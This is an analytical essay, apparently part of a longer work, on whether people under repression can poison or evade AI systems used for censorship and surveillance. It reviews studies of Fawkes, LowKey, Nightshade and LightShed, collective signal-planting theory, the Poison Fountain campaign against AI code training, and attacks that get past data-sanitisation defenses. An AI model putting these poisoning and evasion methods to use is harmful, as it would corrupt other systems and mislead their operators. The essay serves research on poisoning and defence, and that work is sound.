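China's "health code" system shows how officials can misuse this control. During the pandemic, it gave each person a green, yellow or red status, and a red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, people in Henan province who had lost access to their savings in several rural banks wanted to travel and protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian recount that local officials reportedly turned these people's codes red. The officials misused the system's output, and there is no sign that they corrupted a model. But anyone who later trained a model of infection risk on those codes would have trained it to treat the bank customers as infectious.

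Most distortion is probably more mundane than this. Beijing judges local officials by how stable their districts are, so officials have reason to leave protests out of their statistics. If a model is trained on those statistics, its training set includes the days before an unreported protest as examples of calm. Anastasopoulos and Lian warn that automation may make this worse, because leaders are tempted to treat the model's output as fact.

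Officials in many districts have the same incentive, so their errors push in the same direction instead of cancelling out, and they continue for as long as the incentive does. In Hu and Duan's terms, this is a frequent and shifted attack, though here the errors come from the government's own officials. No method in the family of methods they study can guarantee recovery from such an attack. How much these errors reduce a model's accuracy is unknown, because Anastasopoulos and Lian argue from incentives and individual cases and do not measure the effect.

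Rulers have some independent ways to check. Farrell mentions opinion polls that only officials may read, and petition systems for citizens' complaints. But a petition system has the same weakness if officials can interfere with complaints about themselves.

### What self-censorship does to a filter

Eddie Yang's experiment on Chinese censorship provides the best evidence that ordinary people's caution can damage a coercive system. According to Farrell's account, Yang started with 10 million posts from the social network Weibo. He scored them with a political-sensitivity model from an unnamed Chinese social media company to find out which ones a censor would object to. He could then test how well AI learned to censor when its training data came from a more or less repressive environment.

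Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell most in political crises. An earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, attributes the drop during crises to people revealing what they really think. The filter then has to judge kinds of statements that hardly anybody dared to make while it was learning.

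More data from the same source brought only negligible improvement. A simple example shows why. Suppose one post in 1,000 would criticise the leadership if nobody were afraid, and fear suppresses nine in ten of these. A million posts then contain about 100 critical ones instead of 1,000. The operator can collect ten million posts to get 1,000 critical ones, but they will still be the mild or disguised criticisms that people risked publishing, and won't show how people would have worded the criticisms they held back.

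Data from outside China helped much more. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added Chinese-language Twitter posts on similar subjects. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes a two-way flow in which data from democracies is used for repression, and propaganda and censorship affect AI built in democracies.

The two abstracts give the direction of the effect but not its size. The company's model presumably also served as the standard of accuracy. If so, the experiment measured agreement with another imperfect filter. If that filter had also been trained on censored posts, it would make some of the same errors, and the true loss of accuracy could be larger than the one measured. The paper has at least passed expert review, since Purdue University, where Yang now teaches, lists it as forthcoming in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

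A less accurate filter may still be useful to a government. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy* (a different paper from the one on face recognition), tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale, which complements other methods of control. Such a system can help the police find people who write banned posts even if it misses many of the posts.

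### Coded language

People who want to discuss a forbidden subject often disguise it with homophones, puns and euphemisms. This is evasion, but as in the station, any post the filter passes can enter the next training set labelled as harmless. If a human censor recognises a disguised post, that post becomes a training example of what to delete.

Law thinks this favours the public, because people can invent expressions faster than censors can learn them. "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read", he writes. He gives the example of the protesters against China's pandemic restrictions who held up blank sheets of paper, which have no words for a text filter to detect.

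But one of his own examples shows how fast the censors can react. In September 2025, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion surged on Chinese platforms before the censors suppressed it. One man sent a colleague a joke about immortality on WeChat, and it never arrived. "Immortality" is an ordinary word with a long literary history, so the filter probably didn't learn from old posts that it was sensitive. Someone probably added it to a list of banned terms. People could talk freely for a short time, and the platforms apparently didn't need to retrain anything to stop them.

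Law is also less optimistic than Farrell about foreign data, arguing that posts on Western platforms contain little of the coded speech common on Weibo. He cites academic simulations in which foreign data did not make up for the bias. This is compatible with Yang's finding that foreign data significantly improves a filter, since the improved filter can still be much worse than one trained on free speech.

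He therefore suggests that Chinese people on Western platforms write as plainly as possible, so that censors cannot collect examples of coded language there. This would amount to a small data strike, but it might also help the censors. Yang's filter improved because the Twitter posts contained political language that people in China avoid, and plain criticism would give censors more of it. They would need that language in a crisis, when people in China start to speak plainly too.

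### Fear compared with sabotage

No published experiment compares the damage from self-protection with the damage from deliberate poisoning, so the claim that fear does more harm is still a judgement. It is probably right for censorship filters, because fear removes most of the examples the filter needs, whereas resisters trying to mislead it have to produce enough posts to matter and get the censors to label them wrongly.

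Whether the people a policing system targets can corrupt its retraining depends on which records it learns from. If the software uses reports from the public, people can shift patrols by not reporting crimes, but this has no effect on a system trained only on what officers discover. Fear does little to degrade face recognition, and too little is public about military systems to judge.

Resisters also cannot direct fear or choose when the resulting blind spot appears. Most of the time, a filter that can't recognise open dissent does the operator little harm, because there is hardly any to delete. The weakness is also hard to notice in advance, because a test set of censored posts contains few examples that would expose it. Meta's test sets had a similar problem, because they came from the same faulty batch as the training data.

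An operator would find it hard to tell evasion from deliberate poisoning in the data. Suppose people in one city begin to call a protest "going for noodles". Some use the phrase to talk safely. Others know that the platform retrains on posts its filter has passed, and use the phrase as often as they can to train the filter to treat it as harmless. Both groups write the same sentences, and the filter gives them the same label. The operator could look for new accounts or suspiciously regular posting, but ordinary slang also spreads in sudden bursts among people who know each other.

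People's intent in using the phrase hardly matters for repairing the filter. Once a censor understands the phrase, the platform can relabel every post that contains it. Intent matters much more when the police decide whom to arrest. If they treat everyone who used the phrase as a saboteur, other people will have more reason to keep quiet, and on Yang's account the next filter will have even less data to learn from.

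## Whether the operator can wait and repair the damage

Photographs provide the best evidence on how long poisoned data stay harmful. Since 2020, several teams have released tools that alter pictures to mislead the models that use them, and other teams have found ways around most of these tools. An operator who keeps the pictures can often wait for a better method and then use them. Waiting works less well for a system that acts every hour, because its mistakes have consequences before anyone repairs it.

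### What Fawkes and LowKey promised

A face-recognition system usually turns each photograph into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, that describes the face. Two pictures of the same person should produce vectors that lie close together. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, proposed changing a picture so that its vector moves towards somebody else's:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \text{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x\oplus\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta|<\rho$$

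Here $x$ is the user's picture, $x_T$ is a picture of a very different person, and $\Phi$ is the software that computes the vectors. The change $\delta$, which the paper calls a cloak, must stay below a limit $\rho$ so that people don't notice it. A model trained on cloaked pictures learns the wrong features for the user's name. A street camera's photograph of the user lacks those features, so the model identifies the user as someone else.

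Shan and colleagues reported that cloaks protected people more than 95 per cent of the time, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They acknowledged that users rarely control every picture of themselves. Even when half of the training pictures were uncloaked, users could get more than 80 per cent protection by adding a second, false identity to draw matches away from them.

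A year later, *LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) reported tests in which Fawkes did much worse. The paper pointed out that large systems seldom train a model on each person. Instead, these systems use a finished model to compare a new picture with a gallery of named ones. The LowKey tool therefore alters the gallery pictures, pushing their vectors far from where the person's face belongs. It does this for four models at once, in the hope that the change will also work on models its makers have never seen.

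The team altered the gallery pictures of 100 celebrities and measured how often the services still recognised them in ordinary photographs:

| Service and test | Unaltered gallery | Gallery altered with Fawkes | Gallery altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, best match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, best 50 matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, best match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

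The middle row matters because police often want a list of suspects rather than one name, and Fawkes made almost no difference to such a list. Amazon's service may not have been poisoned in the strict sense, since it apparently doesn't train on the pictures customers upload. But the altered pictures still corrupted the records it searched, and an operator has much the same problem repairing them.

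### Training on the altered pictures, or waiting

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested both tools to support their argument that the company moves last. They used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they altered all the stored pictures of one person, then tried to recognise that person in unaltered pictures. They averaged the results over 20 people. An ordinary model got 55 to 77 per cent of the unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 8 per cent for unprotected people.

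They then played the role of a company that had obtained the tools. They altered pictures of up to 265 other people and trained the model to recognise each person in both the altered and the original pictures. Afterwards, the model made no more mistakes on protected people than on anyone else. The team also trained a detector that identified altered pictures with 99.8 per cent accuracy. They warned that police might single out people who had tried to protect themselves.

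To test the effect of simply waiting, the team tried models that nobody had trained to resist the tools. The original Fawkes substantially hindered only the model it was designed against. An updated version from April 2021 made its own target model err on every picture, but failed against a newer model called MagFace. LowKey worked against MagFace but not against CLIP, an OpenAI image model that the team had adapted to faces. It raised CLIP's error rate from about 8 per cent to 16 per cent, which is far too little to rely on.

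These tests involved little waiting. MagFace came out a month before the updated Fawkes, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. The tests show that the tools fail on models their designers had not planned for, which is slightly different from showing that waiting defeats them. A test in which researchers altered pictures of everyday objects to fool four models available in 2015 gives better evidence about the effect of time. Another model from the end of that year classified only 8 per cent of the altered pictures correctly. A model from October 2020 classified 57 per cent of them correctly, compared with 83 per cent of unaltered pictures.

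Improving a tool doesn't protect its early users. The new Fawkes cloak fooled one model completely when used alone, but the same model erred only 6 per cent of the time when half of a person's pictures carried the old cloak and half the new one. A single unaltered picture could also remove much of the protection.

One partial way round this is to add to the archive. *FoggySight* (Evtimov, Sturmfels and Kohno, 2020) used volunteers' decoy pictures to crowd out a person's real ones in a search. If the volunteers knew the company's model, they needed two to four decoys for each unaltered picture. Without that knowledge, they needed more decoys and more visible changes, but could still push Microsoft's recognition rate below 10 per cent. The company could respond by searching only pictures posted before such tools existed, as Radiya-Dixit and colleagues suggest.

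### Nightshade and its removal

The dispute then moved to image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions. Artists objected to companies training these generators on their work without permission. Members of the Fawkes team responded with *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which was presented at a leading security conference in 2024.

Nightshade changes a picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog to people but resembles, say, a cat to the model. If enough of these pictures enter the training set with captions about dogs, the generator starts to draw cats when users ask for dogs. Fewer than 100 altered pictures could change what SDXL, then the newest Stable Diffusion model, drew for a word. So few are enough because even common words appear in a small share of captions. Only about 0.1 per cent of the pictures in one large training set had captions mentioning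 dogs.

This is closer to a self-updating system than face recognition is, because companies often keep training an existing generator on new pictures. Shan and colleagues poisoned a generator with 500 pictures, then trained it on 200,000 clean ones, and the attack still succeeded 84 per cent of the time. That result is less surprising if the poisoned word was about as common as "dog", because only some 200 of the clean pictures would then have shown the generator what it should have drawn.

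Nightshade's developers judged that making large image generators unlearn particular examples was impractical, which left companies with little choice but to go back to an older version. They also argued that Nightshade would be useful even if companies learned to detect it, because a company that discards the altered pictures has stopped training on the artists' work. That might satisfy artists, but people under surveillance would gain much less, since a police system that discards their poisoned data can go on watching them.

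The tools for undoing such changes have improved quickly. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary image-processing software could defeat Glaze and two similar tools, which are meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. The makers of Glaze released a version that resisted the attacks in the paper, but it could not protect pictures that somebody had already downloaded.

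*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that removes Nightshade's changes from pictures. Because anyone can download Nightshade, the team could produce as many altered pictures as they liked and train the software to recognise the changes. It estimates the change in a new picture and subtracts it. LightShed detected 99.98 per cent of Nightshade pictures without a false alarm on clean ones, while two of the general filters that Nightshade's own developers had tried found only 47 per cent. According to the University of Cambridge, where part of the team works, the researchers wanted to warn artists that tools like Nightshade had serious weaknesses.

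By 2026, removing many kinds of image protection no longer required a specialised tool. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used general-purpose image models to clean up protected pictures, which worked to varying degrees against all six schemes they tested. They also tried to build protection that anticipated the attack, but in one test it survived on only 17 per cent of the pictures.

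Pleimling and colleagues cast some doubt on LightShed too. When they used it to remove a protection called Mist, people still clearly preferred images generated from unprotected pictures to those generated from the cleaned ones. The study had only 15 participants and used pictures of cats. It did not test Nightshade or Glaze, so LightShed's result against Nightshade stands, though it may not extend to every other tool.

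Whoever collects published pictures currently has the advantage. But LightShed and the general image models clean pictures before training, so a company whose generator has already been trained on Nightshade pictures still has to restore an older version or retrain on cleaned data.

### What a system does before its repair

A face-recognition company can wait a year if it mainly wants to identify people eventually. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore measured how well a model performed after the countermeasures, and did not count any errors it might have made in the meantime.

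The company's customers can also wait if they keep their recordings. If cameras fail to recognise anybody at a demonstration, the police can't stop the marchers on the day, but they can run a better model over the footage a year later and arrest them then. Poisoning that lasts an afternoon may let people demonstrate that day without keeping them anonymous afterwards.

Many other decisions can't wait. If the station detector overlooks someone at the east stairs, the operator can review the recording later, but the person will have left. A censor can delete a post that a filter let through last week, but the people who read it may still remember it.

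For such systems, the damage depends on how long the operator takes to notice the fault and fix it. Suppose the detector misses 30 long halts a day, the operator notices after ten days, and repairs take one more. Guards will have missed 330 halts, and repairing the model can't undo that. An operator who updates every five hours, as Cursor does, could install a correction the same day. But people or automated checks would still have to notice the fault, because frequent updates alone don't reveal it.

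Retraining on honest data can repair some damage. For the detector that moves its centre a thousandth of the way towards each accepted track, about 700 honest tracks undo half the shift once the poisoners stop. In a station with 50,000 tracks a day, that takes roughly 20 minutes, provided the detector still accepts those tracks. The poisoned generator recovered far more slowly, probably because so little of its new data concerned the poisoned word. Retraining can therefore quickly undo a change to how a system handles common behaviour but have little effect on a change to how it handles a rare case.

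### Restoring an old model, or removing the bad data

When a system doesn't recover by itself, the quickest repair is to reinstall a saved copy of an earlier model. The operator only has to know when the model was last sound, not which records were false. That can be hard to tell if people have lengthened their halts by a second or two each week. A much older copy would be safer, but it would lose more of what the system had learned from honest data.

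Reinstalling the model also leaves the training data unchanged. If the detector trains on the last 30 days of tracks and those still include the poisoned ones, the next automatic update will start to bring the fault back. The operator has to either pause retraining until the poisoned tracks are more than 30 days old or find and remove them.

Poison is harder to remove from behavioural data than from pictures. A tool such as Nightshade leaves a pattern that software can learn to recognise, and the original picture underneath is worth recovering. Somebody who deliberately waits 50 seconds at the stairs leaves an ordinary record of that wait, with no original to restore and nothing in the track itself to distinguish it from that of someone waiting for a friend.

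Even if the operator could identify and remove every poisoned track, the damage would not be fully repaired, because the misplaced boundary also affected which honest tracks were used for retraining. The detector accepted some long halts that it would previously have flagged, and they remain in its training set as "usual". To undo this, the operator would have to go back to the old model and use it to reclassify every later track. That is possible only if the system stored all of them, including the ones it rejected, so it can't be done with an online learner that discards each example after use.

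The old model may also be out of date. Suppose that in January the operator restores a copy from October, and that the station has put a departure board by the east stairs in between. Commuters used to stop there for 20 seconds on average and now stop for 50. The October model flags any halt longer than a minute, so it would send guards after many people reading the board.

Restoring an old model may not remove a censorship filter's blind spot. If people have taught the filter that "going for noodles" is harmless, the censors can bring back a version from before the phrase became a code for protest. But that version never learned that the phrase was suspicious, so it would probably let the posts through too.

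Choosing between the current model and an older copy is hardest for an operator during unrest, when people suddenly change where they go and what they write. The past week's data may have poisoned the current model, but a copy from the month before was trained only on how people behaved when things were calm.

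## Whether enough people can act together under repression

Most of the calculations so far treat the poisoner as a single attacker who controls some share of the data. For resisters, that share depends on how many people take part, and each of them has to hear about the plan, agree to it and carry it out correctly. Hardt and colleagues calculated how large such a group needs to be, but they had gig workers in mind, who risk much less by joining than the targets of a police state would. Repression makes it harder to recruit that many people. It also makes effective action more dangerous, because the patterns that influence a model most are often the ones that best identify the people who produce them.

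### How a group plants a signal

Suppose a freelancing platform trains a model to predict people's skills from their résumés. Some freelancers agree to add an unusual symbol to their résumés and to list themselves as database administrators. They want the model to learn that the symbol goes with that label, so that it will later give the label to any résumé containing the symbol. Hardt and colleagues call this planting a signal. They prove that if the model is the best possible classifier for its training data, the success rate is at least

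$$S \ge 1-\frac{1-a}{a}\,D\,u$$

$S$ is the share of résumés that would get the chosen label if the symbol were added to them. The group makes up a share $a$ of the population, and $u$ is the share of ordinary résumés that already contain the symbol. $D$, the strength of the competing label, is the share of ordinary résumés with the symbol that carry the most common label, minus the share that carry the chosen label. If the symbol appears in several kinds of résumé, $D$ is the largest of these differences. It is 0 if the chosen label is always the most common one, and 1 if some kind of résumé always carries the same other label.

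For example, a group with a 1 per cent share supplies 100 of 10,000 résumés. If $u$ is 0.1 per cent, about ten of the other 9,900 contain the symbol by chance, and if $D$ is 1, all ten count against the group. Ten divided by 100 is 0.1, so the group succeeds at least 90 per cent of the time. If $u$ is 1 per cent, 99 ordinary résumés count against the group's 100, and the group is guaranteed to succeed only 1 per cent of the time.

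The group may do much better than this minimum. If the résumés were identical in every other respect, 100 against 99 would still be a majority, and the best possible classifier would always follow it. The guarantee is low because real résumés differ, and the group might be outnumbered among most kinds of résumé.

The formula has further terms for imperfect classifiers, and Hardt and colleagues corrected those terms in an August 2024 revision. *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) restates the corrected version, which reduces to the formula above when the classifier is optimal.

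### When the group cannot set the labels

Freelancers can list their own skills, but the targets of a coercive system can't register themselves as harmless. For people who control only their behaviour or their words, Hardt and colleagues propose a weaker strategy. Members whose records would get the chosen label anyway add the signal, and the other members leave their records alone. The guarantee for an optimal classifier then becomes

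$$S \ge 1-\frac{1-p}{p\,a}\,u$$

Here $p$ is the lowest chance, across all kinds of record, that an ordinary record gets the chosen label. With the same 1 per cent group and a signal that occurs in 0.1 per cent of ordinary records, the guarantee is still 90 per cent if $p$ is one half. If $p$ is one tenth, the guarantee drops to 10 per cent, and the group would have to make up 9 per cent of the population to raise it back to 90 per cent.

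In an invented social network, users end harmless posts with "greetings to the heron", hoping the censorship filter will learn to pass anything that ends this way, including a call to protest. A post about dinner is almost certain to be labelled harmless, but a call to protest has almost no chance of it. Since $p$ is the smallest of these chances, the formula guarantees nothing. Hardt and colleagues suggest leaving out the inputs for which the chance is very small, but here those are the posts the group most wants to get through. A real filter might still extend what it learned from posts about dinner to calls to protest, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

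The strategy also assumes that adding the signal doesn't change how a post is labeled. If censors grow suspicious of the heron and delete every post that mentions it, the plan backfires.

Some targets might prefer the model to ignore something about them, such as their ethnicity. Hardt and colleagues have a strategy for this too, in which each member gives their own record the label that would be most likely if nobody could see that feature. But this requires statistics about the whole population and control over labels, and people under surveillance usually have neither.

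### Tests on résumés and playlists

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a gig platform, with more than 2,000 training runs. They themselves altered a random selection of the training résumés, then added the symbol to every test résumé and counted how often the model predicted the chosen skill.

Changing both the text and labels of fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés was enough to control the model's output consistently. Changing only the text required altering about a tenth of the résumés that already had the chosen skill, or between 250 and 1,250 résumés, depending on how common the skill was. Even then, the model reliably included the skill in its list of predictions but did not reliably rank it first. A filter that must choose between "publish" and "delete" can give only one answer, so the top-ranked prediction is probably the better comparison.

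Hardt and colleagues suspected that a small $p$ was the cause. They assigned random labels to part of the training data, so that every kind of résumé had some chance of getting the chosen label, and the text-only strategy then controlled the top prediction far more often. A group would therefore benefit if the operator labelled data carelessly. It would also benefit if the operator trained the model for longer, since that made models easier to steer.

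Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, studied music fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. They used a recommendation model that the streaming company Deezer had deployed and a public set of Spotify playlists, treating each playlist as one user. Every simulated fan added the song to a playlist. Putting it in the same position each time achieved very little. Placing it next to carefully chosen songs, either popular or very obscure, worked much better. The fans could find the popular songs just by pooling their own playlists, but to find the obscure ones they had to estimate what everybody else listened to.

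With as few as 60 playlists, less than 0.01 per cent of the training data, the song's share of recommendations was up to 25 times the group's share of playlists. An average song that occurred equally often in the training data was recommended about one-fortieth as often. But 25 times 0.01 per cent is only 0.25 per cent, so fewer than one listener in 400 would have seen the song recommended. That could help an unknown musician, but it would be useless to someone who needs a filter to fail on a particular message.

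The playlist experiment also shows what people can do when they supply the labels themselves. The model learns which song follows which, and each playlist's owner chooses both songs.

### Mistakes, infiltrators and separate groups

In these experiments, every member of the group follows the plan perfectly. Karan and colleagues repeated the résumé test with some members using the wrong symbol or putting it in the wrong place. In some cases, these mistakes reduced the success rate from nearly 100 per cent to just under 60. A group that controlled 0.25 per cent of the data, with one member in ten making mistakes, was more successful than a group twice as large with four in ten making mistakes. It can therefore be better for an organiser to recruit fewer people and instruct them well.

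Karan and colleagues mention infiltrators as another possible source of bad data. In their formula, a member who uses the symbol with the wrong label counts against the group as much as an ordinary résumé that contains the symbol by chance. If ten of the 100 freelancers are infiltrators, the remaining 90 face ten mislabelled résumés as well as the ten that contain the symbol by chance, and the guarantee falls from 90 to about 78 per cent. Police who control the labels would need only one informer to tell them about the symbol, and could then relabel every record that contains it.

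Movements commonly guard against informers by splitting into small cells that know nothing about each other. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) gives formulas for several groups acting on the same model. Groups interfere with each other if their signals overlap and they want different labels. Groups that want the same label don't interfere, even if they have never been in contact, so isolated cells could all aim for the label "harmless" without undermining each other.

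But cells with separate signals don't have the strength of one large group either. If the 100 freelancers split into ten cells of ten, each with its own symbol, and each symbol also occurs in about ten ordinary résumés, then each cell has only about as many résumés as there are counting against it. Its guarantee is 1 per cent instead of 90. To combine their strength, the cells would have to share a symbol, and an informer in any one of them could then reveal the symbol they all use.

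Battiloro and colleagues (2026) show how a group can estimate its chances while knowing little or nothing about the other groups. The estimate normally assumes that each group is a random sample of the population, although they also give a version for groups that differ from the population. Resisters are unlikely to be a random sample, since many may have joined because the system already treats people like them as suspicious.

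Differentially private training would be a further obstacle. *Crowding Out The Noise* examines a form of it that caps how far each record can push the model in one training step and then adds random noise to the total. The paper reports tests on résumés, handwritten digits, pictures of objects and bank customer records. In all four cases, stronger privacy meant a group had to be larger to have the same success. It also made the model less accurate, and the paper concludes that a company can't suppress a group's influence this way without making its product uncompetitive. A secret police force has no competitors, so it might accept the lower accuracy.

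The paper points out that members of a group might want some of this privacy because it makes them harder to identify. It helps protect them from outsiders who can see only the trained model, but not from an operator who already has their records. Under a coercive system, they would therefore lose influence without gaining protection from the operator.

### The Dallas police app and Poison Fountain

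The experiments measured effects on models but had no participants, because the researchers altered the records themselves. In the best-documented real campaigns, people took part, or at least called on others to do so, but nobody measured an effect on a model.

On 31 May 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, the Dallas Police Department asked the public to submit video of illegal activity through an app called iWatch Dallas. Fans of Korean pop music responded with clips of their favourite singers. BuzzFeed News reported that hundreds of them replied to the police on Twitter, and that many people claimed to have sent clips of singers or videos of police violence through the app. The fans recruited openly, and one post quoted by the Star-Telegram urged others to "make it SO HARD for them to find anything besides our faves dancing". Within hours, the police announced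 that the app was down because of "technical difficulties".

Fortune (2020) later cited the episode as an example of the fans' online power, but it is unclear whether the fans caused the outage. On the Monday evening, the police told HuffPost that the app was working again and that they were still determining the cause. The app let people send tips but not see other people's, so outsiders couldn't count the clips. Neither the police nor the app's developer answered questions from the Dallas Observer.

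If the fans did bring down the app, they did it by flooding it. None of these reports mentions a model that learned from the tips, so there may have been nothing to poison. The police also had other ways to make arrests. Late that same Sunday, according to Central Track, they announced that they had arrested and jailed 76 people.

*Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a deliberate attempt at poisoning. The Poison Fountain project, which started in January 2026, asks website owners to link to computer code containing logical errors and other bugs, so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect it. The organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and say they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major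 American AI companies.

When Landymore wrote about the project, nobody knew how many websites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the data. There are reasons to doubt that the project will achieve much. The organisers want to make models worse at programming in general, and working code is plentiful, so they don't have the advantage of a rare trigger, as the 250 documents did. They also offer the material to every website owner, so the companies can get it too and train a filter on it, as researchers did with Nightshade's altered pictures.

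People will recruit strangers in public for such an action when the personal risk seems low, as they did in both campaigns and in the attack on Tay. These cases don't show how many people would join if the operator could imprison them.

### The cost of joining under repression

Hardt and colleagues include a simple model of why anyone would join. A member gets the full benefit of the group's success $S$ but pays a cost $c$. Somebody who stays out pays nothing and still gets a fraction $\gamma$ of the benefit. A purely selfish person joins only if

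$$S > \frac{c}{1-\gamma}$$

Suppose complete success is worth 1 to each member, and people who don't join get half the benefit. If the burden of joining is 0.1, a person gains by joining once the group succeeds more than 20 per cent of the time. Above that rate, everybody has a reason to join and the group sustains itself. If the risk of prison raises the burden to 0.5, a person would gain by joining only if the group succeeded more than 100 per cent of the time, which is impossible, so nobody joins.

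A group that is far too small has little or no success, so its first members take the risk without any benefit until enough others join. Hardt and colleagues imagine an outside backer who pays people to join until the group can sustain itself. A foreign government or an exile organisation might do this, although taking its money would presumably bring a heavier sentence.

The incentives are even worse for the people who slowly shift the boundary at the east stairs. If they succeed, guards ignore longer halts by everybody, so $\gamma$ is 1 and no selfish person would join. A planted signal has better incentives because it helps only those who use it. This model leaves out conviction and loyalty to friends, which do lead people to join protests that could land them in prison.

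### A signal identifies the people who use it

Under repression, a planted signal could also expose the people who use it. In the first example, about 110 résumés contained the symbol, and 100 of them belonged to the group. An investigator who knew the symbol and assumed that everyone using it was a member would be right about 91 per cent of the time. In the example with the more common symbol, only about half of its users belonged to the group. This would hide the members much better, but the guarantee was 1 per cent.

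The two numbers are linked. If $q$ is the share of the signal's users who belong to the group and $D$ is 1, the first formula becomes

$$S \ge 2-\frac{1}{q}$$

A group can therefore guarantee a high success rate only if almost everyone who uses its signal is a member. Members can hide better among bystanders when the competing label is weaker. With $D$ at 0.1, half of the signal's users could be bystanders and the guaranteed success rate would still be 90 per cent. But this requires a signal that ordinary people already use and that the operator labels inconsistently, and resisters can hardly know where to find one.

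The investigator also has to learn what the signal is, and larger groups are worse at keeping secrets. Hardt and colleagues needed roughly 125 résumés when they could change labels and, for the most common skill, roughly 1,250 when they couldn't. If each recruit independently has a 1 per cent chance of informing, a group of 125 has about a 28 per cent chance of containing no informer, and a group of 1,250 has almost no chance. A group that can't change labels may therefore have to be too large to stay secret.

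On a social network, 50 people could write 1,250 posts between them, and the group would have about a 60 per cent chance of containing no informer. The censors could then look for a few dozen accounts that keep sending greetings to the heron.

Members also need to know whether the plan is working, so that they can correct mistakes and decide whether to continue. Freelancers, for example, can see which skills a platform lists for them. *Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) points out that users rarely control whether a provider trains on their data, and proposes that they target the finished model instead. Members pool their queries to build an imitation of the model, then use it to find small changes to their pictures that make the real model classify them correctly. Pooling can be more efficient than acting alone with as few as five to ten people. But this is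 evasion rather than poisoning, and it requires a model that anyone can query and that returns its probabilities.

Censorship filters give some feedback, because people can see whether a public post stays up. But a private message may vanish without the sender knowing, like the joke about immortality on WeChat. A police system gives almost no feedback, because someone the guards don't stop can't tell whether the software didn't flag them or the guards were busy.

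### Coordination without an organiser

Under repression, the most plausible collective action is probably one that nobody has to organise. People who call a protest "going for noodles" protect themselves every time they use the phrase, so each has a reason to use it even if no one else is trying to change the filter. They don't need a membership list or instructions. An informer could still explain the phrase to the censors, but could not name an organiser.

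The phrase also gives its users better cover than the heron does, because many people who write it are only talking about lunch. Their posts help train the filter too. As long as the censors don't notice the phrase's second meaning, these ordinary posts are labeled "harmless" and strengthen the association the protesters need, whereas ordinary résumés with the freelancers' symbol weakened the one the freelancers needed. In the first formula, $D$ is close to 0, so even a common signal hurts the group very little.

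This kind of coordination is hard to direct. Nobody can make the phrase spread by a set date or get everyone to stop using it once the censors understand it. It also works only against systems that people can mislead while going about their lives, which rules out most face recognition.

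## What automated checks catch when no person reviews the retraining

Posts about "going for noodles" can change a censorship filter only if they reach its training set and the platform deploys the retrained filter. When no person reviews either step, software has to stop the poison. It can remove outliers from the new data, limit how much one example can change the model, reject examples that worsen performance on trusted data, or test the new model before release. Each check relies on an assumption, and some kinds of poison violate it.

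### Filters for unusual data

Sanitisation usually means removing outliers, on the assumption that poison looks different from honest data. That assumption is sensible, because an example that closely resembles honest ones should barely change the model. But the filter needs a rule for what counts as unusual, and anyone who knows the rule can try to make poison that passes it.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters on simple classifiers. One discarded examples far from the average of their class, and another discarded examples without close neighbours. Each filter removed the most unusual 5 per cent of every class. All the older attacks they tried failed, so they designed new ones to evade the filters. By adding 3 per cent poisoned data, they raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3 to 24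 per cent and that of a film-review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

The team placed the poisoned examples close together, so a filter that looks for close neighbours accepts them because they are neighbours of each other. Filters based on class averages are harder to fool this way, since 3 per cent of the data can't move an average far. To get past those filters, the team calculated which examples would do the most harm while staying within the permitted distance of the average.

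The attacker in that study knew the honest training data, the test set and the training procedure. Resisters would not know these, but they would produce clusters without trying to. If 50 people agree to halt for just under a minute at the same stairs, each of their tracks has 49 close neighbours.

### Limits on influence and comparisons with trusted data

An operator can limit each example's influence without identifying which examples are poisoned. Training can cap an example's measurements or the change it makes to the model, or penalise large numbers in the model, as the term $\Omega$ in the online-learning rule does. These limits help against a few extreme records, such as emails padded with thousands of words, but do little against many moderate records that all push the model the same way, such as the long halts at the east stairs.

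A stronger penalty can even make poisoning more harmful. Koh and colleagues explain that the penalty leaves the model less able to fit the poisoned examples. The model then has to compromise between them and the honest data, while a more flexible model could learn a few of them as exceptions and still classify everything else correctly.

An operator can check for harm more directly by testing new data against trusted data. Nelson and colleagues, whose padded spam disabled an email filter, also proposed measuring how each new message changes the filter's accuracy and discarding those that lower it. *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021) describes this method as effective but computationally demanding, and unreliable when there are few examples relative to the number of measurements. According to *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks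 Against Naive Bayes* (2018), it can work well in retraining if the operator has separate, uncorrupted data to compare against. Poison already mixed into the stored data is harder to deal with because the operator can't tell which part to suspect.

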